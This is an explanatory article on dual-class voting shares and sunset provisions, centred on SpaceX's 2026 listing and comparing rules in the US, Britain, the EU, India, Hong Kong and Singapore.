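On 13 May 2026, three officials responsible for public pension funds in New York and California wrote to SpaceX about the terms it was reported to be planning. The funds manage more than $1 trillion between them, so even this group would need to put about 5% of its assets into SpaceX to be able to bring a derivative suit. In the letter, Levine, DiNapoli and Frost (2026), in *Letter to SpaceX re*, asked the company to:

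- adopt one share, one vote, or end the supervoting shares within seven years
- remove any rule that makes Musk's dismissal depend on Musk's own consent
- have a mostly independent board, with separate people as chair and chief executive
- drop compulsory arbitration
- drop the 3% threshold for derivative suits
- submit major deals with Musk's other companies to independent directors and a vote of the unaffiliated shareholders

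The last request goes beyond what Delaware now requires, because it calls for both steps in *Match*. The officials had in mind SpaceX's purchase of Musk's AI company, xAI, for stock in February and Tesla's reported $2 billion investment in SpaceX.

SpaceX's June prospectus kept the supervoting shares, the controlled-company exemptions, the arbitration clause and the 3% threshold. Thirteen state financial officers and the Council of Institutional Investors sent another letter. The Comptroller of Maryland's *Comptroller Lierman Joins Coalition of 13 State Financial Officers Urging SpaceX* (2026) announced it on 11 June, the day SpaceX set its offering price.

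The best case for letting SpaceX do this is *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance* (2026), by Carliss Chatman, a law professor in Texas. Chatman describes a choice between two legal systems. Delaware lets companies write many of their own rules, but a judge can still decide whether someone has used them unfairly. Texas enforces what the statute permits and the company has disclosed, so everyone knows the rules in advance. A founder-controlled company whose shares investors are eager to buy may reasonably prefer Texas's system.

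Chatman (2026) adds in *The SpaceX IPO and the New Frontier of Corporate Governance* that American law already lets people buy meme stocks, crypto tokens and shares with no votes, as long as sellers tell them the truth. On this view, critics who want to ban SpaceX's terms should specify which ones are unacceptable even when buyers agree to them. That is a fair demand, and the pension officials' list partly meets it.

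Chatman concedes that index funds may end up owning SpaceX whether or not their investors accept its terms. The argument that shareholders consent to the terms by buying also fails for companies that are already public. The pension officials point out that a listed Texas company can add the 3% threshold by amending its bylaws, so people who bought shares with a full right to sue can lose it afterwards. The exchange rules against midstream recapitalisations do not help them, because those rules protect voting rights, not the right to sue.

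### Selling the shares

Outside shareholders who dislike the founder's control can sell their shares. If enough of them do, the share price falls, which reduces the founder's wealth and makes it more expensive for the company to raise money by issuing stock. At most companies a low price also attracts a bidder who might replace the management, but a controlling founder can block any takeover.

SpaceX's first weeks of trading showed little sign of such pressure. The shares rose to 67% above the offering price in three sessions, then lost more than a fifth of their peak value by 23 June, according to the National Law Review. Buyers might have paid even more for shares with stronger rights, so the early rise does not show that they approved of the terms.

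Investors have the most influence when a company needs their money. SpaceX expected to have about $90 billion in cash after the offering, and it spent about $10 billion on capital projects in the first quarter of 2026, mostly for AI. At that rate the cash would last roughly nine quarters, ignoring its other income and costs and a $20 billion loan due in September 2027. If spending on AI keeps growing, SpaceX may have to raise money from investors sooner, and they could then ask for better terms. Index funds would have little part in that bargaining because they cannot threaten to sell.

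## What is a sunset provision, and where is one compulsory?

A sunset provision is a clause, usually in the charter, that turns supervoting shares into ordinary ones after a set time or when a particular event happens. It can end a founder's extra votes even when nobody can outvote the founder. Each supervoting share normally becomes one ordinary share, so the founder keeps the same stake in the company but has far fewer votes. A founder with 15% of the equity in ten-vote shares has 64% of the votes before the conversion and 15% after it.

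American law and exchanges let companies decide whether to have a sunset provision. India, Germany and France impose time limits. Britain introduced a time limit in 2021 and dropped most of it in 2024.

### What sets off a conversion

Petrucci found at least one sunset provision in 78% of 325 American charters with unequal votes. Many charters have several.

| Trigger | Share of charters |
|---|---|
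| The holder sells or transfers the shares | 71% |
| Ownership falls below a floor | 47% |
| The holder dies or becomes incapacitated | 35% |
| The supervoting shareholders vote to convert | 29% |
| A fixed period ends | 22% |
| The holder stops working for the company | 13% |
| Another event | 7% |

The 78% figure makes founder control look more temporary than it is. A transfer trigger usually converts only the shares that change hands, so a founder's share of the vote can rise when early investors sell first, as it did at Google. Among the companies with automatic conversion that Bebchuk and Kastiel studied, 96% let the controller pass shares to family members, an estate or a trust without losing the extra votes. Conversion by a vote of the supervoting class does not really limit a founder who holds most of that class.

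The other triggers can end control against a founder's wishes. Fixed periods usually last seven or ten years, though the software company Blend Labs chose fifty. The 22% in the table understates how common fixed periods have become, because companies whose period has run out have converted and dropped out of the sample. Petrucci found a fixed period in 46% of companies that had listed in the previous four years.

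Death and incapacity triggers were rare until recently, appearing in only 5% of the charters that companies adopted in the twentieth century. Sumner Redstone's case shows why investors want them. He controlled the media companies CBS and Viacom into his nineties, when he could reportedly no longer speak coherently. His daughter tried to use his votes, the boards resisted, and both companies went through expensive litigation and lost their chief executives. But incapacity can be hard to establish. Under Lyft's charter, a founder counts as incapacitated only if a doctor finds that he cannot do any substantial paid work because of a condition that is likely to be fatal within a year or to last at least that long, so a founder whose judgement has merely declined would keep his votes.

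Departure triggers often have a similar gap. Many charters count a director or consultant as still working for the company, so a founder can give up the chief executive's job and keep control by staying on the board. Bentley Systems, a software company, has a partial sunset in which supervoting shares drop from 29 votes each to 11 once no founder is a director or officer.

Some charters also convert a founder's shares after a divorce, a felony conviction or the breach of a non-compete agreement. Fisch and Solomon (2019), in *The Problem of Sunsets*, knew of no company that would convert them if the founder breached a duty to shareholders.

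### How an ownership floor limits selling

An ownership floor requires founders to keep a minimum stake to retain their extra votes. For example, a founder might start with 30 ten-vote shares out of a company's 100 shares and sell some of them to the public as one-vote shares.

| Founder's remaining stake | Votes with no floor | Votes with a 20% floor |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 81% | 81% |
| 20% | 71% | 71% |
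| 19% | 70% | 19% |
| 10% | 53% | 10% |

The founder could sell two-thirds of the original stake and still have a majority if there were no floor. The floor lowers that limit to one-third, because selling one more share would reduce the founder's voting power by more than fifty percentage points.

An ownership floor of 10%, the most common level, has very little effect at a company with ten-vote shares, because the founder would lose the majority of votes at 9.1% anyway. Bebchuk and Kastiel found ownership floors at 53 of their 122 companies, and 41 of the 53 were at 10% or lower. They call such a clause a fig leaf. The same floor matters more at a company with twenty-vote shares, where a founder could otherwise keep the majority with a stake as low as 4.8%.

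The effect of a floor also depends on what it measures. The internet company IAC's charter sets its floor at 20% of the voting power. If supervoting shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, someone who holds only supervoting shares can have 20% of the votes with just 2.4% of the equity. Snap's floor counts only supervoting shares. Each founder keeps the extra votes until he holds less than 30% of the supervoting shares he had at listing, however many of his other shares he sells. This is one reason the two founders could go down to 2.8% of the equity.

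A founder can also fall below the floor without selling any shares. If a founder owns 22 of 100 shares and the company issues 15 new ones to raise money, the founder's stake drops to 19.1%, below a 20% floor. A company with large capital needs might then avoid issuing stock to keep its founder above the floor. Bebchuk and Kastiel suggest letting the unaffiliated shareholders vote to keep the dual-class structure in such cases.

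They want regulators to make ownership floors compulsory, as the American Stock Exchange once did. From the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, the exchange generally required supervoting shares to lose some of their powers if they fell below a certain percentage of the company's total stock.

### The case against permanent control

Bebchuk and Kastiel base their case for a floor on the small-minority controller, a person who controls a company with 15% of its equity or less. A manager of a company with scattered shareholders may also own very little, but the shareholders can replace that manager. A small-minority controller is as secure in the job as someone who owns 60% of the company, but bears at most 15% of any loss instead of 60%.

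The incentive gets worse quickly as the stake shrinks. A controller who owns a fraction *k* of the company gains from a decision that brings a private benefit *B* and costs the company *L* whenever *B* is greater than *kL*, or

*L* < *B* / *k*.

A controller with half the equity would accept a company loss of up to $20 million for a private benefit of $10 million. The limit rises to $67 million for a controller with 15% of the equity, $100 million at 10% and $200 million at 5%. Bebchuk and Kastiel also count non-monetary benefits, including staying on as chief executive for too long, building an empire and refusing a good offer for the company.

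They call controllers with 10% or less "very-small-minority" and those with 5% or less "tiny-minority". These levels match thresholds in American law. Federal law does not require a shareholder with less than 5% of a company with equal votes to disclose the holding, but the same stake can be enough to control a dual-class company.

Few controllers had reduced their stakes as far as their companies' governing documents allowed. In 2017, 18.9% of the companies in Bebchuk and Kastiel's sample had a controller with 15% or less of the equity. Only 1.6% had a controller with 5% or less, although the governing documents would have allowed this at 30% of the companies. These figures may stay low, because founders who have already sold a lot gain less from diversifying further and owe tax when they sell. But founders sometimes do want to be able to reduce their stakes further without losing control.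 In 2016, Facebook planned to issue non-voting shares, which would have cut the stake Zuckerberg needed for a majority of votes from 12.8% to about 4.3%. It dropped the plan in 2017 after shareholders sued.

In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017) argued that the benefits of founder control tend to fade after a company lists, while the drawbacks tend to grow. Even if a founder never sells a share, their skills may suit the company at listing but not twenty years later, when its business has changed.

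Founders have little reason to give up control when this happens. Suppose a founder owns 10% of a company that would be worth $1 billion more with equal votes. The founder would gain $100 million as a shareholder by giving up control. If control brings private benefits worth $150 million, the founder will keep it, and the other shareholders will miss out on a $900 million gain. Bebchuk and Kastiel therefore want the extra votes to end after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders unaffiliated with the controller extend them.

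Before SpaceX listed, Bebchuk and Kastiel applied the argument to it in *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance*. They asked whether investors who admired Musk at 54 could be sure that he would still be a fitting leader at 74 or 84. If he died or became incapacitated, control would presumably pass to his heirs or to the managers of his trusts, whom the prospectus did not name. Musk holds about 42% of the equity, far more than a small-minority controller, but Bebchuk and Kastiel say the structure would let him reduce his stake without weakening his control.

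### The investors' seven-year standard

The Council of Institutional Investors prefers equal votes from the start, but its 2018 petitions proposed a seven-year limit on supervoting shares as a fallback. Shareholders could renew those shares for up to seven years at a time, but only if a majority of the outstanding shares in each class approved, with the classes voting separately and each share carrying one vote. The public's class could therefore block a renewal despite the founder's extra votes.

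Seven years has since become a common standard. Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, generally recommends voting against the chair of a board's governance committee if the company has unequal voting rights and no reasonable sunset, which it generally takes to mean seven years or less. The pension officials who wrote to SpaceX in 2026 also asked for seven years. Studies of how valuations change as companies age give some support for that number, but none identifies the right year for a sunset at any particular company.

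### Is a fixed date the wrong tool?

Fisch and Solomon take no position on whether dual-class shares are good for companies, but they object to compulsory time limits because nobody can know at listing when a founder's control will stop being useful. The software company Workday listed in 2012 with a twenty-year limit, when its two founders were 71 and 46, and it is hard to see why twenty years would be right for both. Seven years could be far too long for a founder whose plan is bad from the start, and too short for a company developing a cancer drug, which can take six to fifteen years to reach the market. The R Street Institute also called a compulsory limit extremely unwise in *Time-Based Sunsets and the Problem of Early Unifications of Dual-Class-Share Structures* (2019), a letter to Nasdaq opposing the council's petition.

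Fisch and Solomon prefer triggers tied to events that weaken the case for founder control, such as the founder's death, departure or sale of shares. These triggers can also take effect sooner than a time limit. Yelp, the review site, listed in 2012 with a seven-year limit and a 10% floor, and the floor ended its unequal votes in 2016.

But an event trigger does nothing about a founder who stays in the job, keeps the shares and gradually loses touch with the business, whereas a time limit can end that founder's control. A renewal vote makes the choice of year less important. Companies can also use both kinds of trigger, and every charter in Petrucci's sample with a time limit also had an event-based trigger.

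A fixed date could also distort a founder's behaviour as it approaches. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, calls the date a "sharp cliff". A founder who expects to lose control next year has a reason to arrange favourable deals now, to send new opportunities to another business, or to sell the controlling stake at a premium that other shareholders do not receive. This is probably the most serious objection, because it applies even if the date is well chosen. Courts can review some of these deals, but they cannot stop a founder from putting less effort into the company before leaving.

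A charter could make the founder's loss of control less abrupt by lowering the votes per share in stages. A founder with 15% of the equity has 64% of the votes at ten votes per share, 47% at five and 26% at two. The founder would still lose majority control at some point, but would keep considerable influence for a while and so have less reason to take what they can from the company before the deadline.

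Conversion also exposes the company to a takeover all at once, and a bidder who knows the date can wait for it. When Fisch and Solomon wrote, they knew of only three companies whose time limits had run out (Groupon, MaxLinear and Texas Roadhouse), plus Yelp, whose shares had converted under its floor. Analysts had expected a bid for Yelp, but no buyouts had followed at any of these companies. Four companies are too few to settle the question, and a takeover at a good price would benefit shareholders anyway. The objection is stronger if the founder is pursuing a long project that a buyer would abandon.

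### Would shareholders ever vote to renew?

Fisch and Solomon doubt that a renewal vote can protect a good founder's control. Public shareholders have a conflict of interest because they gain control, which is valuable, if they vote no. Defenders of dual-class shares say that the market cannot judge a founder's long-term plans. If that is true at listing, shareholders may be no better at judging them seven years later.

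Public shareholders have a conflict of interest when they vote on a founder's continued control, but the founder's conflict is usually larger. Suppose the public owns 85% of a company and the founder owns 15%. If continued control would add $1 billion to the company's value, public shareholders would give up $850 million by voting no, so they would do so only if they valued control at more than that. If continued control would instead reduce the company's value by $1 billion, the founder would still keep it in return for private benefits of just over $150 million. If a side with a conflict has to decide, it is better to choose the one that bears most of the gain or loss.

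Shareholders of The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, have also agreed to an extension. The company's charter would have ended its unequal votes when the supervoting shares fell below 10% of the total. As that point approached, shareholders approved an amendment to keep the structure for longer in return for other governance changes. A Delaware court upheld the amendment in 2022 because of the procedural safeguards around it, according to Petrucci. The case shows that shareholders will sometimes approve an extension and that a deadline gives them something to bargain with, though it doesn't show that they vote wisely.

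Fisch and Solomon conclude that companies and investors should develop better event-based triggers themselves, because too little is known to justify requiring any kind of sunset. That position is reasonable given the evidence they had, but its weakness is that founders help write the charters. Only 13% of the charters in Petrucci's sample contain the obvious rule that extra votes end when the founder stops working for the company.

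### Where the law sets a time limit

Few places require a time limit. Hong Kong and Singapore rely on events, such as the founder leaving the board. The main time limits are these:

| Jurisdiction | Time limit after listing | Possible extension |
|---|---|---|
| India, since 2019 | 5 years | Up to 5 years |
| Britain, premium listings, 2021 to 2024 | 5 years | None |
| Britain, since July 2024 | None for individuals; 10 years for institutional investors | None |
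| Germany, since 2023 | 10 years | Up to 10 years |
| France, since 2024 | 10 years | Up to 5 years |

India's rules are the closest to what the investors' council wants. In 2019 India's securities regulator began to let technology companies list with superior voting shares, which carry between two and ten votes each. Only founders in executive positions can hold them, and the holders' total vote cannot exceed 74%. The shares convert into ordinary shares on the fifth anniversary of the listing unless shareholders other than the founders vote to extend them. They convert earlier if the founder dies, resigns or loses control in a merger. On some matters, including deals with the founder and the appointment of independent directors, they carry only one vote each.

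Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the premium segment of the London market, which had the strictest rules, to dual-class companies in December 2021. It allowed up to twenty votes per share for five years, and only directors could hold these shares. The extra votes counted only when shareholders tried to remove the holder from the board and, after a change of control, on any matter. This gave founders five years of job security and a defence against takeovers, which is much less than American founders get.

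The FCA replaced those rules in July 2024 as part of a wider effort to attract listings. Its new category for commercial companies has no maximum voting ratio and no time limit on supervoting shares held by founders and other individuals. Institutions that invested before the listing can also hold supervoting shares, but for no more than ten years. The extra votes now count on most matters, but not on certain decisions reserved for holders of the listed shares, such as whether to delist.

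Britain therefore kept its five-year limit for less than three years. Even the first founders subject to it would not have reached the deadline before the rules changed, so the episode provides no evidence of how companies fare after a compulsory sunset. It does suggest that a compulsory sunset is hard to keep if founders can list elsewhere without one, much as the NYSE found with its ban on unequal votes.

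### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2810* (2024) instead requires member states to allow multiple-vote shares, its term for supervoting shares, at companies listing for the first time on a multilateral trading facility. These venues have lighter rules than the main exchanges and are typically used by smaller companies. Some member states had banned such shares, so founders who wanted them had to move their companies abroad. States can still set their own rules for the main exchanges. The directive does not cover non-voting shares or loyalty shares, which gain votes once a shareholder has held them long enough.

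Each state must provide these safeguards:

- A qualified majority of the shareholders' meeting, meaning more than a simple majority, has to approve the creation of multiple-vote shares or any later change to the voting rights. Each class whose rights are affected also votes separately.
- The state must either set a maximum voting ratio or make the most important decisions pass a second test, based on the share capital or on separate class votes.
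- Companies must disclose their share structure and the known holders of multiple-vote shares with more than 5% of the votes, and trading venues must label the shares.

Sunsets are optional. A state may end the extra votes after a set time, after a particular event, or when the holder transfers the shares, retires, becomes incapacitated or dies.

The compulsory safeguards leave founders with a lot of control. The directive does not limit how high the maximum ratio can be. A state that chooses the second test must exempt the appointment and dismissal of directors, so a founder with 15% of the equity and 64% of the votes could still choose the board. The test would stop that founder from changing the company's constitution without other shareholders' support, because they own 85% of the capital.

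Member states had until 5 December 2026 to comply with the directive. Several changed their rules before it was final. Germany's 2023 law allows up to ten votes per share and ends the extra votes after ten years or when the shares are transferred. France passed its law in June 2024. Italy raised its maximum from three votes per share to ten in the same year, without adding a time limit. Sweden has long allowed some shares to carry up to ten times as many votes as others.

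Spain was much further behind and had not begun to legislate by 23 July 2026, and its company law ties votes to the nominal value of each share, with few exceptions, according to Osborne Clarke's *Multiple voting shares* (2026). The law firm expected Spain to do the minimum and allow multiple-vote shares only for companies joining these smaller markets for the first time. The European Commission must report by December 2028 on how well the directive works and whether to extend it to more companies.

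## How do Hong Kong and Singapore limit weighted votes?

Hong Kong and Singapore kept new companies with unequal votes off their exchanges until 2018. Both now admit them, but unlike American exchanges they limit who can hold the extra votes, how many votes a share can carry and which decisions those votes can settle. Neither sets a time limit on the extra votes. Hong Kong, where the official term is weighted voting rights, loosened its rules in July 2026, so the founder of a large company there can now hold a majority of the votes with about half the stake previously needed.

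### How Hong Kong lost Alibaba

Hong Kong's ban on weighted votes dated from December 1989, according to slides by the law firm Charltons. The exchange required a share's voting power to bear a reasonable relationship to its equity. HKEX, the company that owns the exchange, later said this meant that two shareholders with equal equity must have equal votes.

The Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba wanted to list in Hong Kong in 2013. It proposed letting a partnership of about thirty people, mostly senior managers, nominate most of the board however few shares they owned, but it did not ask for supervoting shares. Hong Kong would not make an exception, so Alibaba listed on the New York Stock Exchange in September 2014 and raised $25 billion, then the largest public offering in history. Its decision set off a debate about the ban, according to the South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong's stock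 regulator opposes proposal for weighted voting rights*.

In June 2015 the exchange concluded that there was enough support to consult on a draft proposal to admit some companies with weighted votes. But the board of the Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), the city's securities regulator, had to approve any change to the listing rules, as HKEX's *The Exchange's Response to the SFC's Statement* (2015) acknowledged. The board unanimously declined to support the draft, according to the SFC's *Statement On The SEHK's Draft Proposal On Weighted Voting Rights* (2015).

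The SFC thought Hong Kong's markets and reputation would suffer if weighted votes became common. It also objected to using a very high market value to decide which companies could have them. The exchange's Listing Committee abandoned the draft that October, though it described it as "its best effort" to deal with the concerns, according to Charltons' *Hong Kong Drops Weighted Voting Rights* (2015).

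Chinese technology companies kept listing in New York, where exchanges let founders keep control even though they had often sold large stakes to venture capital funds. Hong Kong responded in April 2018 by adding Chapter 8A to its listing rules, which began allowing weighted votes. Singapore, which was competing for some of the same companies, followed in June. Its company law had allowed public companies to issue shares with unequal votes since 2016, but its exchange had not yet listed companies with such shares.

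Alibaba would not have qualified under the new chapter. The exchange still refuses to list companies that give certain people control of the board out of proportion to their shares, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Hong Kong Listed Company*. Alibaba listed in Hong Kong in 2019 under a separate exemption for Chinese companies that had listed in New York or London by 15 December 2017.

### Who can hold the votes, and how many

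In Chapter 8A, *Weighted Voting Rights*, HKEX still calls one share, one vote the best way to align shareholders' interests. It allows weighted votes as an exception for innovative, fast-growing companies, which can adopt them only when they first list.

Holders of weighted votes must be directors when the company lists. The exchange also expects them to have an active executive role and to have been materially responsible for the company's growth. A venture capital fund therefore cannot hold weighted votes, although in Britain it can for up to ten years.

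The extra votes must come from a class of shares that otherwise has the same rights as the ordinary shares. Until July 2026, each share in that class could carry at most ten votes. This ruled out shares like the Ford family's and a single share with a fixed majority of the votes, such as Anthropic's.

Holders of the weighted shares must together normally own at least 10% of the company's equity at listing. The other shareholders must always have at least 10% of the votes. A founder with ten-vote shares reaches the voting limit at about 47% of the equity, so it rarely matters at companies whose founders have sold most of their stock. It would prevent a listing like Snap's, which offered the public only non-voting shares.

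After listing, a company cannot raise the number of votes per weighted share or the proportion of its shares that carry weighted votes. American exchanges usually let a company issue more shares of an existing supervoting class.

The Hong Kong limit also applies to share buybacks. Suppose a founder owns 10 ten-vote shares and the public owns 90 ordinary shares, so the founder has 52.6% of the votes. If the company buys back 20 of the public's shares, the founder's voting power would otherwise rise to 58.8%. Under Chapter 8A, the founder must convert two weighted shares into ordinary ones, which keeps the weighted class at 10% of the company's shares and limits the founder to 53.9% of the votes.

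### Decisions that ignore the extra votes

On some matters every share has one vote, including the founder's:

- changes to the company's constitution
- changes to the rights of any class of shares
- the appointment or removal of an independent director
- the appointment or removal of the auditors
- a voluntary winding-up of the company

A founder with 10% of the equity in ten-vote shares has 52.6% of the votes on an ordinary resolution but only 10% on these matters. The difference matters most for independent directors. At an American controlled company, the founder elects them along with the rest of the board. In Hong Kong, at least a third of the board must be independent, and the other shareholders can decide who fills those seats. They still cannot outvote the founder on the remaining directors, so they cannot choose the management.

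Ordinary shareholders cannot use these votes to abolish the founder's control, because reducing the rights of the weighted class also requires that class's consent. The exchange says the list is meant to protect ordinary shareholders from changes imposed on them.

Shareholders with 10% of the votes, counted at one vote per share, can call a meeting and add resolutions to its agenda. This is a much lower barrier than SpaceX's bylaws set. But a resolution outside the five reserved matters would still fail if a founder with a majority of the votes opposed it.

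In Hong Kong, a separate rule covers deals between a company and its founder. HKEX's *Listing Framework Competitiveness Review* (2026) explains that nobody with a material interest in a connected transaction (a deal between the company and an insider) may vote on the resolution to approve it. If a listed company wanted to buy its founder's start-up and the deal was large enough to need shareholder approval, the other shareholders would decide. This gives outside shareholders stronger protection before a deal happens than they have in Delaware, where approval by a committee of two disinterested directors has been enough to protect most such deals from legal challenge since 2025.

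### When the votes end, and who checks

A founder's weighted votes end permanently if the founder:

- dies
- leaves the board
- becomes unable to do a director's job, in the exchange's judgement
- becomes unfit to be a director, for example because of a fraud conviction
- transfers the shares or hands control of their votes to someone else

The weighted voting structure ends once none of the original holders has any weighted shares. A founder can hold the shares through a trust or private company, but the extra votes cannot pass to a child or successor. This is much stricter than the usual American charter, which lets the founder's family inherit the extra votes.

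Chapter 8A shares one weakness with many American charters. Founders need an executive role at listing, but afterwards they only have to remain on the board to keep their weighted votes. The other shareholders cannot vote them off the board, because the weighted votes count in elections of directors.

Each company with weighted votes must also have a corporate governance committee made up only of independent directors. The committee reviews whether managers are running the company for the benefit of all shareholders, checks each year that the founder has followed the rules, and makes recommendations on conflicts of interest, including share awards to the founder. It reports twice a year and cannot veto anything, but the company must disclose its recommendations on conflicts or explain why it has not. Ordinary shareholders can decide who sits on the committee, so a founder has less power over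 it than over a typical American board committee.

The company must keep a compliance adviser for as long as it has weighted votes. It must print the warning "A company controlled through weighted voting rights" on the front of its reports and announcements. The short name of its stock ends in the letter W, so investors can see from a list of prices which companies have unequal votes. The marker does not show the size of the gap between votes and ownership, which the proposed American bills would require companies to disclose.

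If a company breaks the rules, the exchange can suspend trading in its shares or cancel the listing. In a March 2026 consultation paper, HKEX contrasted this approach with the American one, in which shareholders can sue relatively cheaply through class actions after an abuse. That comparison is less accurate for companies such as SpaceX, whose bylaws forbid class actions.

### What changed on 24 July 2026

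The March paper proposed relaxing several of these rules. The exchange adopted all the proposals with minor modifications on 24 July, and they took effect the same day, according to HKEX's *Exchange Publishes Consultation Conclusions on Proposals to Enhance Listing Competitiveness* (2026).

| Requirement at listing | Before | Since 24 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Market value, with no revenue test | HK$40 billion | HK$20 billion |
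| Market value, with a revenue test | HK$10 billion and HK$1 billion of revenue | HK$6 billion and HK$600 million of revenue |
| Most votes per weighted share | 10 | 20 if the company is worth at least HK$40 billion, otherwise 10 |
| Founders' minimum stake | 10%, with case-by-case exceptions | 10%, or as little as 5% if the stake is worth at least HK$4 billion |

HK$40 billion is about US$5.1 billion, and HK$4 billion is about US$510 million. The exchange also widened its definition of an innovative company. A company can now qualify through a new business model without any new technology, for instance by showing that its revenue has grown by at least 30% a year and that it holds a prominent position in its industry.

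The change to the minimum stake was partly a clarification. The exchange could already accept less than 10% if the stake was worth a very large amount, and it gave the example of a company worth more than HK$80 billion. It had set no written lower limit, so the 5% floor is stricter in that respect. A founder with 5% of a company in ten-vote shares would have had only 34.5% of the votes, but the higher voting ratio gives the same stake a majority.

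### Five per cent of the equity, 51% of the votes

By the usual formula, a founder with a 10% stake in ten-vote shares has 52.6% of the votes, and one with a 5% stake in twenty-vote shares has 51.3%. In both cases, a founding group that holds the minimum stake and uses the highest permitted ratio starts with a narrow majority.

A company must be worth at least HK$80 billion for a 5% stake to be worth HK$4 billion. At smaller companies the minimum stake is higher:

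| Company's value at listing | Smallest stake allowed | Founder's votes at 20:1 |
|---|---|---|
| HK$40 billion | 10% | 69.0% |
| HK$50 billion | 8% | 63.5% |
| HK$60 billion | 6.7% | 58.8% |
| HK$80 billion or more | 5% | 51.3% |

The founder in the last row could easily lose the majority. With 5 of 100 shares, the founder has 100 votes and the public has 95. If the company issued just six new ordinary shares, the founder's share of the votes would drop to 49.8%. A founder who expects the company to raise a lot more money would need a larger stake at listing to keep the majority, because Hong Kong does not allow founders to hold a fixed percentage of the votes, as some American founders do.

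Founders with larger stakes gain more from the increase from ten to twenty votes per share. With ten votes per share, a founder who owns 10% of the company can sell less than a tenth of that stake before losing a majority of the votes, compared with more than half of it with twenty. Chapter 8A does not require founders to keep a minimum stake after listing.

HKEX argues that a stake worth HK$4 billion is enough to align a founder's interests with other shareholders' interests. That is plausible for some decisions. Suppose a founder would reduce the company's value by 5% by staying on too long as chief executive. A founder with 5% of an HK$80 billion company would lose HK$200 million, while one with 10% of an HK$6 billion company would lose only HK$30 million. If both value the job equally, the founder of the larger company has more reason to leave.

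The argument fails when the founder's private gain grows with the company's loss, as when the company overpays for the founder's other business. But the founder cannot vote on this kind of deal, so the two rules partly make up for each other's weaknesses. Neither rule helps much with a founder who sincerely believes in a bad strategy.

### Who answered the consultation

The exchange received 73 responses, including 21 from law firms and 18 from professional bodies and industry associations. Investment firms sent only three, an employee of an investment firm sent one, and retail investors sent three. The named respondents included BlackRock and the Asian Corporate Governance Association.

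Of those who gave a view, 61 supported the 20:1 ratio and seven opposed it, while 57 supported the lower minimum stake and six opposed it. These figures are weak evidence of what shareholders want, because lawyers, accountants and banks earn fees when companies list. The exchange also counts an association as one response however many investors it represents, and its totals do not show how each type of respondent answered.

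Opponents of the 20:1 ratio said it would entrench the mismatch between ownership and control and become the standard for every company large enough to use it. The exchange replied that ten votes per share is still the most common ratio in the United States, which has no cap, and this is a good answer to the objection that 20:1 would become standard.

Others objected to measuring a founder's stake in dollars instead of as a percentage of the company, especially when share prices are volatile or falling. The HK$4 billion test applies only at listing, so a founder whose stake later loses half its value keeps the same votes.

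Three respondents pointed out that the two changes together would let someone with 5% of a company hold 51% of its votes. The exchange agreed that this was possible in the most extreme case, but again relied on the HK$4 billion minimum. It rejected a suggestion to keep the 10% minimum stake for companies with more than ten votes per share, which would have prevented the combination. It can still refuse a company whose structure it considers an "extreme case", but it has not yet explained what counts as one.

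Even some supporters wanted more protection. A few asked for the extra votes to end after five to ten years, or for regular votes on whether to continue them. In a joint response, CFA Society Hong Kong (2026) and the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, asked for narrow eligibility rules, measures against avoidance, independent oversight, and one vote per share on matters prone to conflicts of interest.

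The exchange refused to add a time limit because mainland China, Singapore, Britain and the United States do not impose one on individual founders. India, Germany and France do, but the exchange did not mention them. It also declined to require a minimum stake after listing, arguing that this could preserve founders' control indefinitely by making them keep their shares. That argument applies to a duty to hold shares, but not to an ownership floor like those in American charters, which ends the extra votes if a founder's stake falls below it.

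### Singapore's version

Singapore's exchange, SGX, has similar rules but is more flexible about succession. Rule 210(10) of its Mainboard rules sets out the permitted structure. The comparison that HKEX published in March 2026 shows the main differences:

| | Hong Kong since July 2026 | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Special minimum size | HK$20 billion, or HK$6 billion with enough revenue | None |
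| Holders | Directors | Directors, or a group with a responsible director |
| Most votes per share | 10, or 20 at large companies | 10 |
| Minimum stake at listing | 10%, or 5% if worth HK$4 billion | None listed |
| Votes reserved for other shareholders | 10% | 10% |
| Can the extra votes outlast the founder? | No | Yes, if other shareholders approve |
| Time limit | None | None |

A company with unequal votes can list in Singapore at a much smaller size than in Hong Kong. It has to meet only the ordinary financial tests, one of which requires a market value of S$150 million (about HK$900 million) and a profit in the latest year. SGX then assesses whether the company is suitable by considering its business model, its record, the founder's contribution and whether sophisticated investors have backed it, but does not require it to be innovative.

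For certain matters, SGX's Rule 730B requires an "enhanced voting process", in which each supervoting share has only one vote. As in Hong Kong, these matters include changes to the constitution and to class rights, the appointment and removal of independent directors and auditors, and winding up. Singapore's list also includes delisting and reverse takeovers, in which a private business gets a listing by taking over a listed company.

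Supervoting shares convert into ordinary ones if the holder sells or transfers them, or if the responsible director stops serving for any reason, including death, incapacity and retirement. A group of holders, such as a family, can avoid conversion by appointing a new responsible director. Otherwise, shareholders can use the enhanced voting process to let the extra votes continue. The holder, the proposed recipient, the director concerned and their associates cannot take part in that vote.

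This resembles the renewal vote that Bebchuk and Kastiel recommend, except that an event triggers it rather than a date. Unlike Hong Kong's rule, it lets shareholders keep a successor they trust. But a founder who stays on the board never faces the vote, and a family that can replace its responsible director may not face it either.

Singapore has revised its listing rules since 2025 without raising the 10:1 cap. In October 2025 SGX moved towards a more disclosure-based system, lowered its profit test and opened possible routes to listing for companies that do not yet have revenue. In January 2026 SGX and the Monetary Authority of Singapore consulted on a Global Listing Board, which would make it easier for companies to list on both SGX and Nasdaq.

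Few companies have used Singapore's rules for weighted votes. The best-known companies with weighted votes to list there, the financial group AMTD International in 2020 and the electric-car maker NIO in 2022, already had their main listings in New York. Hong Kong requires such companies to be much larger than Singapore does, yet it had admitted 21 of them as primary listings by the end of 2025. Singapore's looser size requirement has not been enough to attract many founders.

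### AI developers in Hong Kong

The first two developers of large language models to list in Hong Kong listed a day apart in January 2026, with different voting structures. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has one vote per share, while MiniMax, which makes language and video models, has weighted votes and the W in its stock name. MiniMax listed before the July changes, so its weighted shares can carry no more than ten votes each. The exchange rejected requests to let existing companies move to twenty votes per share.

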